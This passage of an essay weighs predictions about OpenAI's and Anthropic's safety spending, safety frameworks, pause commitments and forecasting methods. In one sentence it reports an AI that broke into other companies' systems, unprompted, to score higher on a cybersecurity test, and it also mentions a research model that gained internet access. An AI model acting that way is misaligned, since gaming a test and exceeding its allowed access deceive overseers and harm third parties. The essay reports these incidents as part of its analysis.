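Former employees also had a financial reason to keep quiet. OpenAI's separation agreements allowed it to take back the equity of anyone who criticised the company, and people who refused to sign could lose theirs too. Altman said he had not known about the clause, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company would change it. While the clause was in force, a former employee's silence was poor evidence that they had no complaints.

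The best-known departure from Anthropic is Jacob Coxon's in September 2026. Nolan reports that he spoke to more than 100 protesters outside the company's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading. One resignation from a company of more than 5,000 people is little evidence of how it treats its safety staff, and Hubinger has publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger, which suggests that people with the same worries still work there. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with building a relatively strong safety culture but considers it inadequate.

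Some people who left OpenAI are no happier with Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

### What the labs spend on safety

Anthropic published an estimate that safety work used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research driven by AI systems used about 12 percent. The company warns about AI building better AI, but it gave that work about twice as much compute as safety. The two categories may overlap.

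Anthropic's 6 percent is not directly comparable to OpenAI's 20 percent, because Anthropic's figure is a share of research compute, whereas OpenAI promised a share of all the compute it had secured by a certain date. Many safety experiments also need fewer chips than training a large model does, so the share of staff working on safety could be well above 6 percent. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company, but they have not yet reported, so the only source for the estimate is Anthropic itself.

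OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to its computing costs (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The 2023 promise involved the same figure but was for Superalignment, which was supposed to find ways to control much stronger models, whereas the monitoring catches bad behaviour in the models OpenAI has now. Still, a company in a close race would not choose to spend so much on monitoring it thought useless.

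Figures for safety staff are less complete. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) asked companies how many technical employees worked mainly on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic named their teams but gave no numbers. The Chinese company Z.ai answered "10+" for its safety team.

Anthropic said in November, according to Nolan, that it had moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Most came from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models). The company was also moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. A hundred people are about 2 percent of the company but probably a much larger share of its model builders. Because Anthropic hasn't said how many people worked on safety before, outsiders can't calculate how much the safety teams grew.

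| Measure | Figure | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power promised to Superalignment | 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023 | OpenAI |
| Computing power Superalignment received | 1–2% | The *New Yorker* |
| Superalignment staff when the team ended | About 25 | Kahn |
| Added cost of OpenAI's safety monitoring, August 2026 | About 20% | OpenAI |
| Safety's share of Anthropic's research compute, one week in July 2026 | About 6% | Anthropic |
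| Anthropic staff moved to safety and security by November 2026 | Dozens, with more than 100 to follow | Anthropic |

The OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion for health research and for "AI resilience", which includes independent testing and safety research. In March 2026 it committed to spending at least $1 billion of it within a year. That deadline has not passed, and the foundation has not said how it will divide the money between the two causes.

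Published research is easier to check, because anyone can read it. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers cited technical research as one reason for Anthropic's high marks. OpenAI told the institute that it had started a blog to share its alignment work earlier, including tests of whether people can monitor a model's reasoning. The number of papers is weak evidence of how much a lab invests in safety, since each lab chooses what to publish and one good paper can matter more than twenty others.

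Habryka guessed in 2026 that almost half of all AI safety talent worked at Anthropic. He had reason to guess high because he was arguing that the field had invested too much in company policies, but even a quarter would be an unusual concentration. The supporters' prediction about resources has partly come true at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic has attracted many safety researchers but gives safety a modest share of its research compute. OpenAI broke its clearest promise but later accepted a large monitoring cost.

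Critics predicted that the labs would devote a smaller share of their resources to safety as they grew. OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team supports this prediction, but the figure from Anthropic covers only one week, so it can't show a trend.

### Whether companies would have funded this research anyway

Karnofsky rejected Habryka's original claim that most of Anthropic's safety work was organised around its Responsible Scaling Policy. He thought the policy had given a lot of that work a framework, but that much of the work would have made sense anyway. After lowering his estimate to 15 to 20 percent, Habryka still credited the policy with much of the company's effort on cybersecurity and public communication, and with its choice of which safeguards to build first.

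If Habryka's revised estimate is right, removing the pause commitment threatened only a minority of Anthropic's safety work. The roadmap that replaced the commitment has also produced at least one result. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its "bug bounty" programme, which pays people for finding such flaws. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and said it had "moderate confidence" of success. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons filters. Anthropic judged its own success, but it had written down the goal, the deadline and its confidence beforehand, which few people on either side of the dispute have done.

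Habryka thought the rest of Anthropic's safety work depended mostly on which alignment problems researchers believed they could solve and which alignment work would help sell products. A sceptic can take the second point further and argue that any successful AI company would have paid for this research. Customers want models that follow instructions. Filters against misuse reduce the risk of lawsuits, and stronger security protects the model weights, which are among a company's most valuable assets. Training from human preferences began partly as safety research and helped make chatbots usable.

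xAI is a useful test of this argument. It sells a leading chatbot and faces many of the same customers and legal risks, yet the Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" there. Commercial interest alone evidently doesn't guarantee much investment. Google DeepMind does nearly as well as OpenAI in the institute's ratings, but its founders also worried about dangerous AI, so it isn't a clean example of a purely commercial developer.

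The sceptic's argument is strongest for security and misuse filters. It is weaker for research into whether a model is hiding its aims, because few customers would pay extra for such research today.

### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic hoped in September 2023 that other labs would adopt policies like its own and start a race to the top. Amodei has since explained how he thinks hiring drives such a race. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice.

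He doesn't name a practice that spread in this way, but safety frameworks are the best example with public dates. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks by February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set in advance. By the time Anthropic's policy had reached version 2.2, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve developers.

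Competitors did publish frameworks like Anthropic's, as predicted, but it is less clear how much Anthropic caused this. A LessWrong commenter who criticised the company on other grounds in 2024 thought its policy had probably been a substantial catalyst. But METR was promoting the idea independently, and the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit. OpenAI might well have written a framework without Anthropic's example, perhaps a few months later.

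Christiano had expected some companies never to adopt such policies voluntarily. His forecast has no deadline of its own, but judged by the one in the Seoul promise, it was borne out. Mistral and Z.ai made that promise, and neither had published a full framework by the summer of 2026. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not signed, had none either. Some slower companies did catch up, including Meta and xAI, which had no framework in mid-2024 but published one later. American and European legal requirements probably encouraged the most recent updates, so those updates are weaker evidence of voluntary copying.

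### Whether quality spread as well

A company can publish a framework without doing much of what it describes. The Future of Life Institute tries to measure this gap with an index, whose latest edition covers nine companies and evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, from testing for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Each expert could weight the 37 indicators as they wished. The institute then averaged their grades, counting an A as 4 points and a C as 2.

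| Company | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not rated | F | 0.33 | F |

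The grades showed no general improvement over those six months. Only Meta's improved, while four companies' grades fell. If competitors were rising to meet Anthropic's standard, most grades should have improved. Letter grades can exaggerate small changes in the scores, and OpenAI was only 0.02 points short of another C+. Some of the changes may also come from the institute's new indicators for serious incidents and military use, or from a new expert on the panel.

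The results do support the claim that the two safety-motivated labs are ahead of the rest. Anthropic led in five of the six areas and OpenAI in the other. Anthropic's first place is more convincing because the institute and its panel were unlikely to flatter it. The institute had called for an industry-wide pause in 2023, and the panel included Sneha Revanur, the founder of Calvin's group, Encode.

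The same experts gave both labs a D+ for "existential safety", meaning their plans for preventing the most extreme disasters, and called the industry's efforts so far "entirely inadequate". A lab can therefore be ahead of its competitors on safety and still be far from safe. The critics have mostly complained that the labs are not safe enough.

The institute has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. It can't easily distinguish a lab with poor safeguards from one that has good safeguards but publishes little about them, and it can't judge how much companies spend on protecting their model weights. A lab that publishes a lot may therefore get a higher grade than its safeguards justify.

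A direct test avoids some of these problems. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, measured how much it would cost an attacker to make four leading models help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held, while those on Google's and xAI's did not. Google and xAI had both published frameworks by then. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defences that some developers already use, so a company that fell short could have improved by copying its competitors.

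Some substantive safety measures did spread, at least between the two safety-motivated labs. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, and two months later OpenAI turned on stronger biological safeguards for a new ChatGPT agent. Karnofsky thinks that the practice of testing for dangerous abilities and adding matching safeguards has changed companies' behaviour considerably. But the two labs' models were reaching similar capabilities at about the same time, so OpenAI might have added its safeguards then even if Anthropic had not.

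In 2025, Jennifer Wang and three colleagues looked for public evidence that sixteen companies had kept the voluntary commitments they had made earlier to the White House. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, though they may do more about security than they disclose.

### Whether competitors copied the retreat

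If Anthropic's good practices influence its competitors, its bad ones may too. In October 2024, Anthropic gave itself more freedom to lower its safeguards if a competitor was careless. OpenAI added a similar provision to its framework in April 2025. By mid-2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and some had made their promises depend on what competitors did.

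The order of events suggests that OpenAI may have copied Anthropic's exception, though it could also have thought of it independently, since both companies faced the same competition. But the timing is about as strong as evidence of influence here as it is for the original frameworks, so a supporter who credits Anthropic with spreading the frameworks because it published first should also accept that it may have helped to spread the exception.

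Constantin reports that OpenAI held back training before Anthropic did, and that in August Anthropic saw no need to do the same. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that within hours of Amodei's November essay, Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had taken a similar step with its next flagship model. A lab can hardly reschedule a large training run in an afternoon, so OpenAI had probably decided before it read the essay. Anthropic's example may have affected when OpenAI announced the delay, but it probably didn't affect the delay itself.

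The embedded evaluators that Amodei promised in September better support his case. On 16 November, OpenAI said in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it was beginning similar assessments with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It also published rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and what the assessors may publish, so it had adopted more than the name. But OpenAI may have been responding to the White House, which had recommended similar steps in an accord with the industry.

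Companies also improve for reasons other than a competitor's example. In July the institute's reviewers told OpenAI to assess the risks of its models before staff used them widely. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a review that a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use. By then one of the company's research models had gained access to the internet, and that incident may have persuaded OpenAI more than the reviewers or Anthropic did.

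| Who | When | Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Superalignment will get 20 percent of the computing power secured so far | Not borne out |
| Supporters | From 2023 | OpenAI and Anthropic will put unusual resources into safety | Partly borne out |
| Critics | From 2023 | Safety's share of Anthropic's resources will shrink as it grows | Cannot be resolved |
| Supporters | From 2023 | Competitors will publish frameworks like Anthropic's | Borne out |
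| Supporters | From 2023 | Competitors will match the labs' safety practices | Partly borne out |
| Critics | From 2023 | Competitors will copy only the labs' products | Not borne out |
| Christiano | October 2023 | Some companies will never adopt such policies voluntarily | Borne out |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | Its own testers will match its bug bounty participants by January 2027 | Borne out |
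| OpenAI Foundation | March 2026 | It will spend at least $1 billion within a year | Too early to say |

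## How much the results should change anyone's mind

The five families of predictions produced fifty verdicts, twenty-five each for supporters and critics. Lobbying predictions count once for each lab because OpenAI and Anthropic behaved differently. Supporters include the labs and people who backed their policies, even when their forecasts were gloomy. Critics include sceptical journalists, traders and commenters, and the critic who relayed a forecast from Anthropic employees.

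| Side | Subject | Borne out | Partly borne out | Not borne out | Too early to say | Cannot be resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | OpenAI | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Supporters | Anthropic | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Supporters | Both labs or the industry | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Critics | OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Critics | Anthropic | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Critics | Both labs or the industry | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
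| **All supporters** | | 4 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| **All critics** | | 7 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

On a simple count, the critics have done better. The gap is widest for OpenAI, where no supporter's prediction fully came true and no critic's prediction failed outright. For Anthropic, the two sides are much closer. Critics did best on pausing, where three of their predictions came true and none failed. Supporters did best on safety investment, where three came true and one failed.

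### What a count leaves out

A count gives every prediction the same weight, though some were much easier than others. Anthropic's forecast about its own testers concerned a goal its staff could work towards. Christiano's forecast that some companies would never volunteer a safety policy needed only a few holdouts to come true. Muehlhauser (2019) points out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that anyone can collect correct forecasts by predicting that the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. He suggests comparing forecasters with a baseline, such as a simple poll from the same date.

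Only the dispute over whether Anthropic's security commitments would make it pause has much of a baseline. Early traders in Habryka's market put the chance of a pause at 35 percent, and so the chance of no pause at 65 percent. A critic who was certain there would be no pause gave that outcome only about one and a half times the probability the traders did.

Small decisions about which side to credit with a forecast can also change the totals. If the forecast from Anthropic's employees were credited to them instead of to the critic, the critics would have six hits and the supporters five.

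### Likelihood ratios

After Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, Mowshowitz wrote that everyone who had said such commitments wouldn't hold should get "Bayes points". The phrase refers to Bayes' theorem, a rule for changing beliefs in response to evidence. How many points they should get depends on the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the event was under each view:

Likelihood ratio = probability of the event on the critics' view ÷ probability on the supporters' view

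New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

In simplified form, critics think a safety-motivated lab gives up restraint whenever restraint puts it at a real disadvantage, and supporters think the lab will sometimes accept that disadvantage for safety. The probabilities that follow are made up to show the arithmetic.

Suppose dropping a pause promise had a probability of 0.9 on the critics' view and 0.6 on the supporters' view. (Supporters can also expect a lab to drop a badly written promise.) The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, which favours the critics. Now suppose a costly voluntary delay had a probability of 0.2 on the critics' view and 0.5 on the supporters' view. That ratio is 0.4, which favours the supporters.

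Someone who starts with even odds and multiplies them by both ratios gets 0.6 to 1, or a probability of 37.5 percent (0.6 divided by 1.6). Although the critics were right about the promise, this person becomes less confident in their view overall, because the delay was the more surprising event.

Neither ratio is large. The statistician Harold Jeffreys classed ratios below about 3.2 as "barely worth mentioning", and 0.4 is equivalent to 2.5 in the other direction. Other plausible inputs reverse the result:

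| Dropping the promise: critics' and supporters' probabilities | Costly delay: critics' and supporters' probabilities | Combined ratio | Chance that the critics' view is right, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.6 | 37.5% |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.2 and 0.5 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.5 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.4 and 0.5 | 2.4 | 71% |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.2 and 0.5 | 0.4 | 29% |

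A supporter who told people in 2023 that the promise was binding should use about 0.3 for the decision to drop it. Karnofsky, who had always expected these policies to change dramatically, could reasonably use 0.9.

The right numbers for Anthropic's training delay are also debatable. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company moved more than 100 technical employees off "the teams dedicated to pushing the frontier", which makes the delay and the staff moves together look like a large sacrifice. But the share price rose, and the delay itself may postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days. If Anthropic gave up little, critics had less reason to be surprised, and 0.4 is a better guess than 0.2.

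People who start with different beliefs will still disagree after applying the same ratios. The original combined ratio of 0.6 lowers 80 percent confidence in the critics' view to 71 percent, and 20 percent confidence to 13 percent.

Many events that people argue about have a likelihood ratio close to 1. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he didn't think it was "a genuine call to slow down" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). A sincere company would probably make such a call, but an insincere one might too, since it required Anthropic to give up almost nothing. The call should therefore change few minds about the company's sincerity.

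A pause can also have a ratio close to 1. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that a security breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. An AI had broken into other companies' systems, without being told to, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Almost any company would have stopped in that situation, as with OpenAI's September pause.

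### Hits that share a cause

Suppose three of the critics' predictions have come true, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if, whichever view is right, one prediction coming true doesn't change the chance of the others. In that case the combined ratio is about 3.4, which would turn even odds into a 77 percent chance that the critics are right.

The three events are not independent if they all happened because competition erodes voluntary restraint. After a lab drops one promise under pressure, even a supporter should expect it to drop others. In the made-up example, a supporter might now give each of the next two retreats a probability of 0.9, and a critic 0.95. The ratio for each later retreat is then only 1.06, so the combined ratio for all three is about 1.7, rather than the 3.4 that independence would give. If the first retreat made the others certain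 on both views, the combined ratio would stay at 1.5.

The critics' seven hits describe only about four separate developments, because four of the hits rest mainly on Anthropic's decision of February 2026. Those four are Habryka's two forecasts, Samin's forecast about dropped promises, and the forecast by Hubinger's reader that competition would discourage pausing. Hubinger's miss rests on the same decision. Competition helped to cause all of these developments.

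Supporters can make the same mistake. Anthropic's training delay, its 14-day wait and its transfer of researchers all appeared in one essay on 30 November. All three probably came from one change of mind among the company's leaders, so they are weaker evidence than three decisions made independently in different years.

People often fail to notice such connections. In the experiments in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) found that many participants double-counted information that reached them by more than one route. Most could do the necessary calculations but approached the problem in the wrong way, and directing their attention to the underlying independent signals had large effects on their beliefs. A reader who sees ten posts about the same broken promise faces a similar problem.

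People may be more likely to count the same evidence twice when it supports the answer they want. Bolte and Fan (2022) gave participants signals about how they had done on an IQ test, some of which might be repeats. Participants tended to miss that identical signals probably came from the same source, and they missed it more often when the news was good. This difference disappeared when the signals had nothing to do with their own ability. If the same happens in arguments about AI labs, each side will notice repetition mostly in the other side's evidence.

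A shared cause could be either character or competition. The AI safety writer Rob Bensinger suggested character: he thought he might have predicted the two labs better by assuming that many people in their circle easily rationalise breaking promises and taking huge risks. If competition explains the broken promises, any company in the same position would probably have broken them too, so they are weaker evidence about the character of Anthropic's founders. More dropped promises wouldn't help us choose between these explanations, because we would expect them under both. Anthropic's refusal of the military's terms is somewhat better evidence against the character explanation, because leaders who rationalised everything would have found a reason to agree.

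### Which predictions survive

The fifty predictions are not a random sample of what people expected. Somebody wrote each one down, and somebody later remembered or quoted it. When a company breaks a promise, people search old forums for whoever foresaw it, but they have much less reason to look for someone who wrongly doubted a promise the company kept.

Luck alone can make a forecaster look impressive. If a hundred people each guess ten coin tosses, about one will get at least nine right. Many people have commented on Anthropic's policies, and some would have been right whatever the company did. A correct prediction is therefore weak evidence for the forecaster's view, unless we know how many others tried and what else that person predicted.

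Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who warned against judging futurists only by the ones whose big successes made them famous. Muehlhauser noticed that people who think long-range forecasting works list old forecasts that look prescient, while skeptics list embarrassing failures.

Selecting people for a famous success can even favour bad forecasters. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) used a formal model, two laboratory experiments and professional economic forecasts to show that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. Someone who often makes extreme forecasts will predict more of the rare events but will usually be less accurate the rest of the time. In the economic data, the analyst who correctly predicted the most unusual events had the worst overall accuracy. His forecasts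 missed by 41.5 percent on average, compared with 17.4 percent for the others, according to Harvard Business Review's *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*. Warwick Business School gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, who was one of the few to foresee a rise in inflation but had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods.

A critic who expects every promise to fail will correctly predict every failure, so we also need to know how that critic did on promises the labs kept. Samin's list is useful because it includes a prediction that was clearly wrong. This problem matters less for Anthropic's pause commitment, because predicting that it would not cause a pause was never an extreme forecast, and most traders agreed with it.

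Who grades the predictions can matter as much as who selects them. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, asked volunteers to judge 172 predictions about 2009 that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had published a decade earlier. In one group, 42 percent of the assessments were "true" or "weakly true", compared with 30 percent in another. Kurzweil himself counted 102 of 108 predictions as correct in one tally and 127 of 147 in another, or 94 and 86 percent.

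Part of the difference may come from how people divide a text into predictions. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, which gave Kurzweil credit for an obvious prediction.

Grading could also reverse the ranking of critics and supporters, because thirteen of the fifty verdicts are "partly borne out". Among the predictions that can be judged so far, supporters would score 4 out of 17 and critics 7 out of 15 if every partial success counted as a failure. If partial successes counted as full successes, supporters would score 11 out of 17 and critics 13 out of 15. A grader who was generous to supporters and strict with critics could put supporters ahead, at 65 percent to 47 percent.

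Memory adds a smaller error. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students in Israel to estimate the probability of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union. Later, without warning, they asked the students to recall their estimates. About three-quarters of the students generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, with the proportion rising from 67 percent after two weeks to 84 percent after three to six months. The researchers' fitted line implies that students typically remembered an original estimate of 50 percent as a little over 70.

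Later research suggests that hindsight bias is not usually large. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined 122 studies in *The hindsight bias* and found an average correlation of only 0.17, so knowing the outcome explained about 3 percent of the variation in people's judgments. Most of the fifty predictions also survive in writing, which protects them from this bias. Habryka's forecast about Anthropic's ASL-4 security rules does not, so it deserves less weight than the one he made when he opened his market.

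### Three different conclusions

People use the same record to argue about who predicts the labs' conduct better, whether the labs honored the trust people placed in them, and whether founding the labs reduced the danger from AI. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others.

Karnofsky, for example, shares the critics' forecast that voluntary policies won't make leading companies slow down much, but not their opinion of Anthropic.

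Whether the labs betrayed people's trust depends on what they led people to expect, and on whether they had clearly reserved the right to change their minds. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh accused Anthropic and its staff of presenting the 2023 commitments as firmer than they were, and of using them to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety and argue for voluntary promises when governments were more willing to regulate. Drake Thomas granted that the policy had played some part in recruitment, though he thought talk of not pushing the frontier had mattered more. He disputed the charge about regulation, because he understood the commitments as a way to make regulation more likely. Whether anyone predicted what Anthropic would do has no bearing on whether it betrayed people's trust.

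Whether founding a lab reduced the danger is a comparison with a world in which nobody founded it:

Effect on risk = risk with the lab − risk without the lab

Predictions about a lab's conduct concern only the world with the lab, so they don't show whether the lab made a catastrophe more or less likely. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe would have been 10 percent without a particular lab. If the lab keeps every promise but speeds up the race, the chance might rise to 12 percent. If it breaks several promises but finds a safety method that its competitors adopt, the chance might fall to 9 percent. It could equally well be keeping promises that goes with lower risk. Estimating the real numbers requires knowing how much the labs accelerated AI, which is still unsettled.

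A lab's conduct still matters when the expected benefit depends on it. Supporters who thought Anthropic would reduce risk mainly by binding itself to stop lost most of their reason for supporting it when it removed its pause commitment. Those who were counting on its research into powerful models lost much less. For those who expected it to win strong laws, its lobbying record is more relevant. Supporters rarely said how much of the benefit they expected from each of these, so they and critics can disagree about how much a broken promise weakened the original argument.

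### Promises and consequences

Even people who agree on all the facts may judge them differently. After the February change, the commenter 1a3orn observed that its critics tended to talk about broken promises and duties, while its defenders tended to talk about the greater good. Habryka thought both were right.

Someone who cares most about promises will think it wrong to break one even if the result is good. Employees joined Anthropic and supporters backed it partly because of what it had told them, and they can't take those decisions back. This reader mainly needs to know exactly what the company said, including any warning that it might change the policy.

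Someone who cares most about consequences would ask what would have happened if Anthropic had kept its promise and paused. Sam Bowman, who works at Anthropic, said the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like", and that the new policy was an attempt to find commitments with more leverage. If pausing alone would only have put less careful companies ahead, dropping the promise may have been the better choice.

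But broken promises have consequences too. Mowshowitz argued that this one made it harder for labs and governments to trust each other in future, which could matter a great deal if they ever need to negotiate a joint slowdown. So a person who judges only by results might condemn the change more strongly than someone who thinks Anthropic gave fair warning.

The slowdowns of 2026 divide people in the same way. Someone interested only in results would value a month's delay equally whether a rule required it or a chief executive chose it. Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) in September that the temporary changes of pace so far were "a good first step". He also wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", because a company that slows down voluntarily can speed up again whenever it likes.

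## How to register predictions about lab conduct in advance

Many of the fifty verdicts depended on decisions a scorer had to make afterwards, such as what "pause" meant, which deadline to use and which side a forecast belonged to. People who pre-register a prediction make those decisions when they publish it with its probability and resolution criteria, before anyone knows the outcome.

A forecast from October 2026 shows the difference this would make. On the 28th, Mowshowitz wrote that he had concluded from Anthropic's share filing that pacing the frontier "is not something they will do on their own", apart from admitting outside evaluators. Thirty-three days later, Anthropic announced that it had unilaterally delayed a training run by six weeks. He looks wrong, but he could answer that six weeks is too short to count as pacing. Nobody could prove otherwise, because he had given no minimum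 length.

### The procedure

The first step is to find an event to which the two sides assign clearly different probabilities. An organiser can ask a few people on each side for rough estimates and drop any question where the answers are close. Suppose a supporter gives a 95 percent chance that Anthropic's next report on risk will appear on time, and a critic gives 85 percent. If the report does appear on time, the odds in favour of the supporter's view rise by a factor of only 1.12. Other questions are uninformative because both sides expect a "no". In autumn 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 0.1 percent chance that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce before 2026 that it was pausing all training above a certain size for safety reasons. No pause came, and the result didn't help to decide between the two views.

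The organiser then writes the resolution criteria. For Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the organiser has to define when the 14 days begin, which models count as new, and whether asking the model to fix a bug in training code breaks the promise. Even careful wording leaves odd cases. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discusses a prediction market on whether Iran's supreme leader would be "out of power", which was defined to include being "prevented from fulfilling his duties". Read literally, that could include being stuck in a lift for half an hour. Stating what the question is meant to find out gives the judge a reason to reject such readings.

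The criteria should also name a source, with a date or version. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic changed one paragraph of its share filing twice in fifteen days. In October the company warned that it might not notice a sharp acceleration in its research until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it dropped a sentence saying that none of its current models exceeded the relevant danger threshold. A question that cited only "the filing" could have had different answers depending on which version was used.

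Someone without a stake in the answer has to apply the criteria. The rules for outside reviewers in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) are a good starting point. The reviewing organisation can have no financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers can't have a relative, partner or housemate there. A judge should have no such ties to labs or to the campaign groups that oppose them. Both sides should also agree on a substitute judge, as Habryka did for his market on Anthropic's security commitments.

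Next, each participant records a probability under their own name. An average for "the critics" would hide the difference between someone who thinks Anthropic is lying and someone who thinks it will be outcompeted.

Finally, participants write down what they will concede. Mowshowitz's promise to admit he was wrong about pauses was a start, but a concession can also include numbers. Suppose a supporter gives Anthropic an 85 percent chance of keeping its promise of a 14-day wait through 2027, and a critic gives it 50 percent. A reader who starts at even odds between the two views, and accepts both figures as fair to them, should move to 63 percent confidence in the supporter's view if Anthropic keeps the promise and drop to 23 percent if it doesn't. A breach moves the reader about twice as far because the average of the two forecasts makes it about half as likely as compliance. Anyone who finds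 those shifts unreasonable should object before the year begins.

### Five markets on one announcement

The best-documented failure of this kind of question concerns ASL-3, the tier of Anthropic's policy for models that could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. Manifold, a play-money prediction site, had at least five open markets on when a model would reach ASL-3.

Mowshowitz ran the largest of these markets. His first, Manifold's *Will any LLM released by EOY 2024 be dangerously ASL-3*, attracted 74 traders and resolved "No" on 1 January 2025. He kept the same rules for the next year's market, *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3*. Under those rules, he would decide by his "best judgment", giving great weight to Anthropic's own statements. The title confused at least one trader, who asked whether the model had to be one that Anthropic's policy forbade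 it to release, and was told that any released ASL-3 model would count.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards, which it called "a precautionary and provisional action". It could no longer clearly rule out that the model passed the threshold, but had not determined that it definitely did. One trader bought "Yes" and asked Mowshowitz to pay out. Another quoted Anthropic's statement and argued that the market was about what a model could do, not which safeguards Anthropic applied. Mowshowitz replied that having to deploy the precautions made the model ASL-3, because "that's how actual danger works!" The market resolved "Yes" on 23 May.

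He was within his rules. But traders who had relied on Anthropic's statement lost, and the other markets handled the same announcement differently.

The creator of Manifold's *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-3* planned to resolve it "Yes" the next morning, but held off after a trader pointed out that the criteria required an announcement "without hedging". In Manifold's *When will there first be an AI system that qualifies as ASL-3?*, the creator provisionally counted the announcement, then waited six months, as the criteria required, in case an older model turned out to have qualified first. The creator of another Manifold market said "not yet" in May. By November 2025 this creator found Anthropic's system cards "fairly confusing" but planned to count a later model, Opus 4.5, because Anthropic said it had judged ASL-3 safeguards appropriate. That statement, again,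 described the safeguards. Manifold's *When will Anthropic first train an AI system* depended on the date Opus 4 finished training, which its creator did not have and planned to poll users for a best guess at.

Asking three separate questions would have avoided most of this: whether Anthropic would apply ASL-3 safeguards to a released model, whether it would state that a released model had passed the threshold, and whether a named outside evaluator would say so. In May 2025 the answer to the first was yes and the answer to the second was no. A critic and a supporter could have agreed on both answers while still disagreeing about whether the precaution reflected well on Anthropic.

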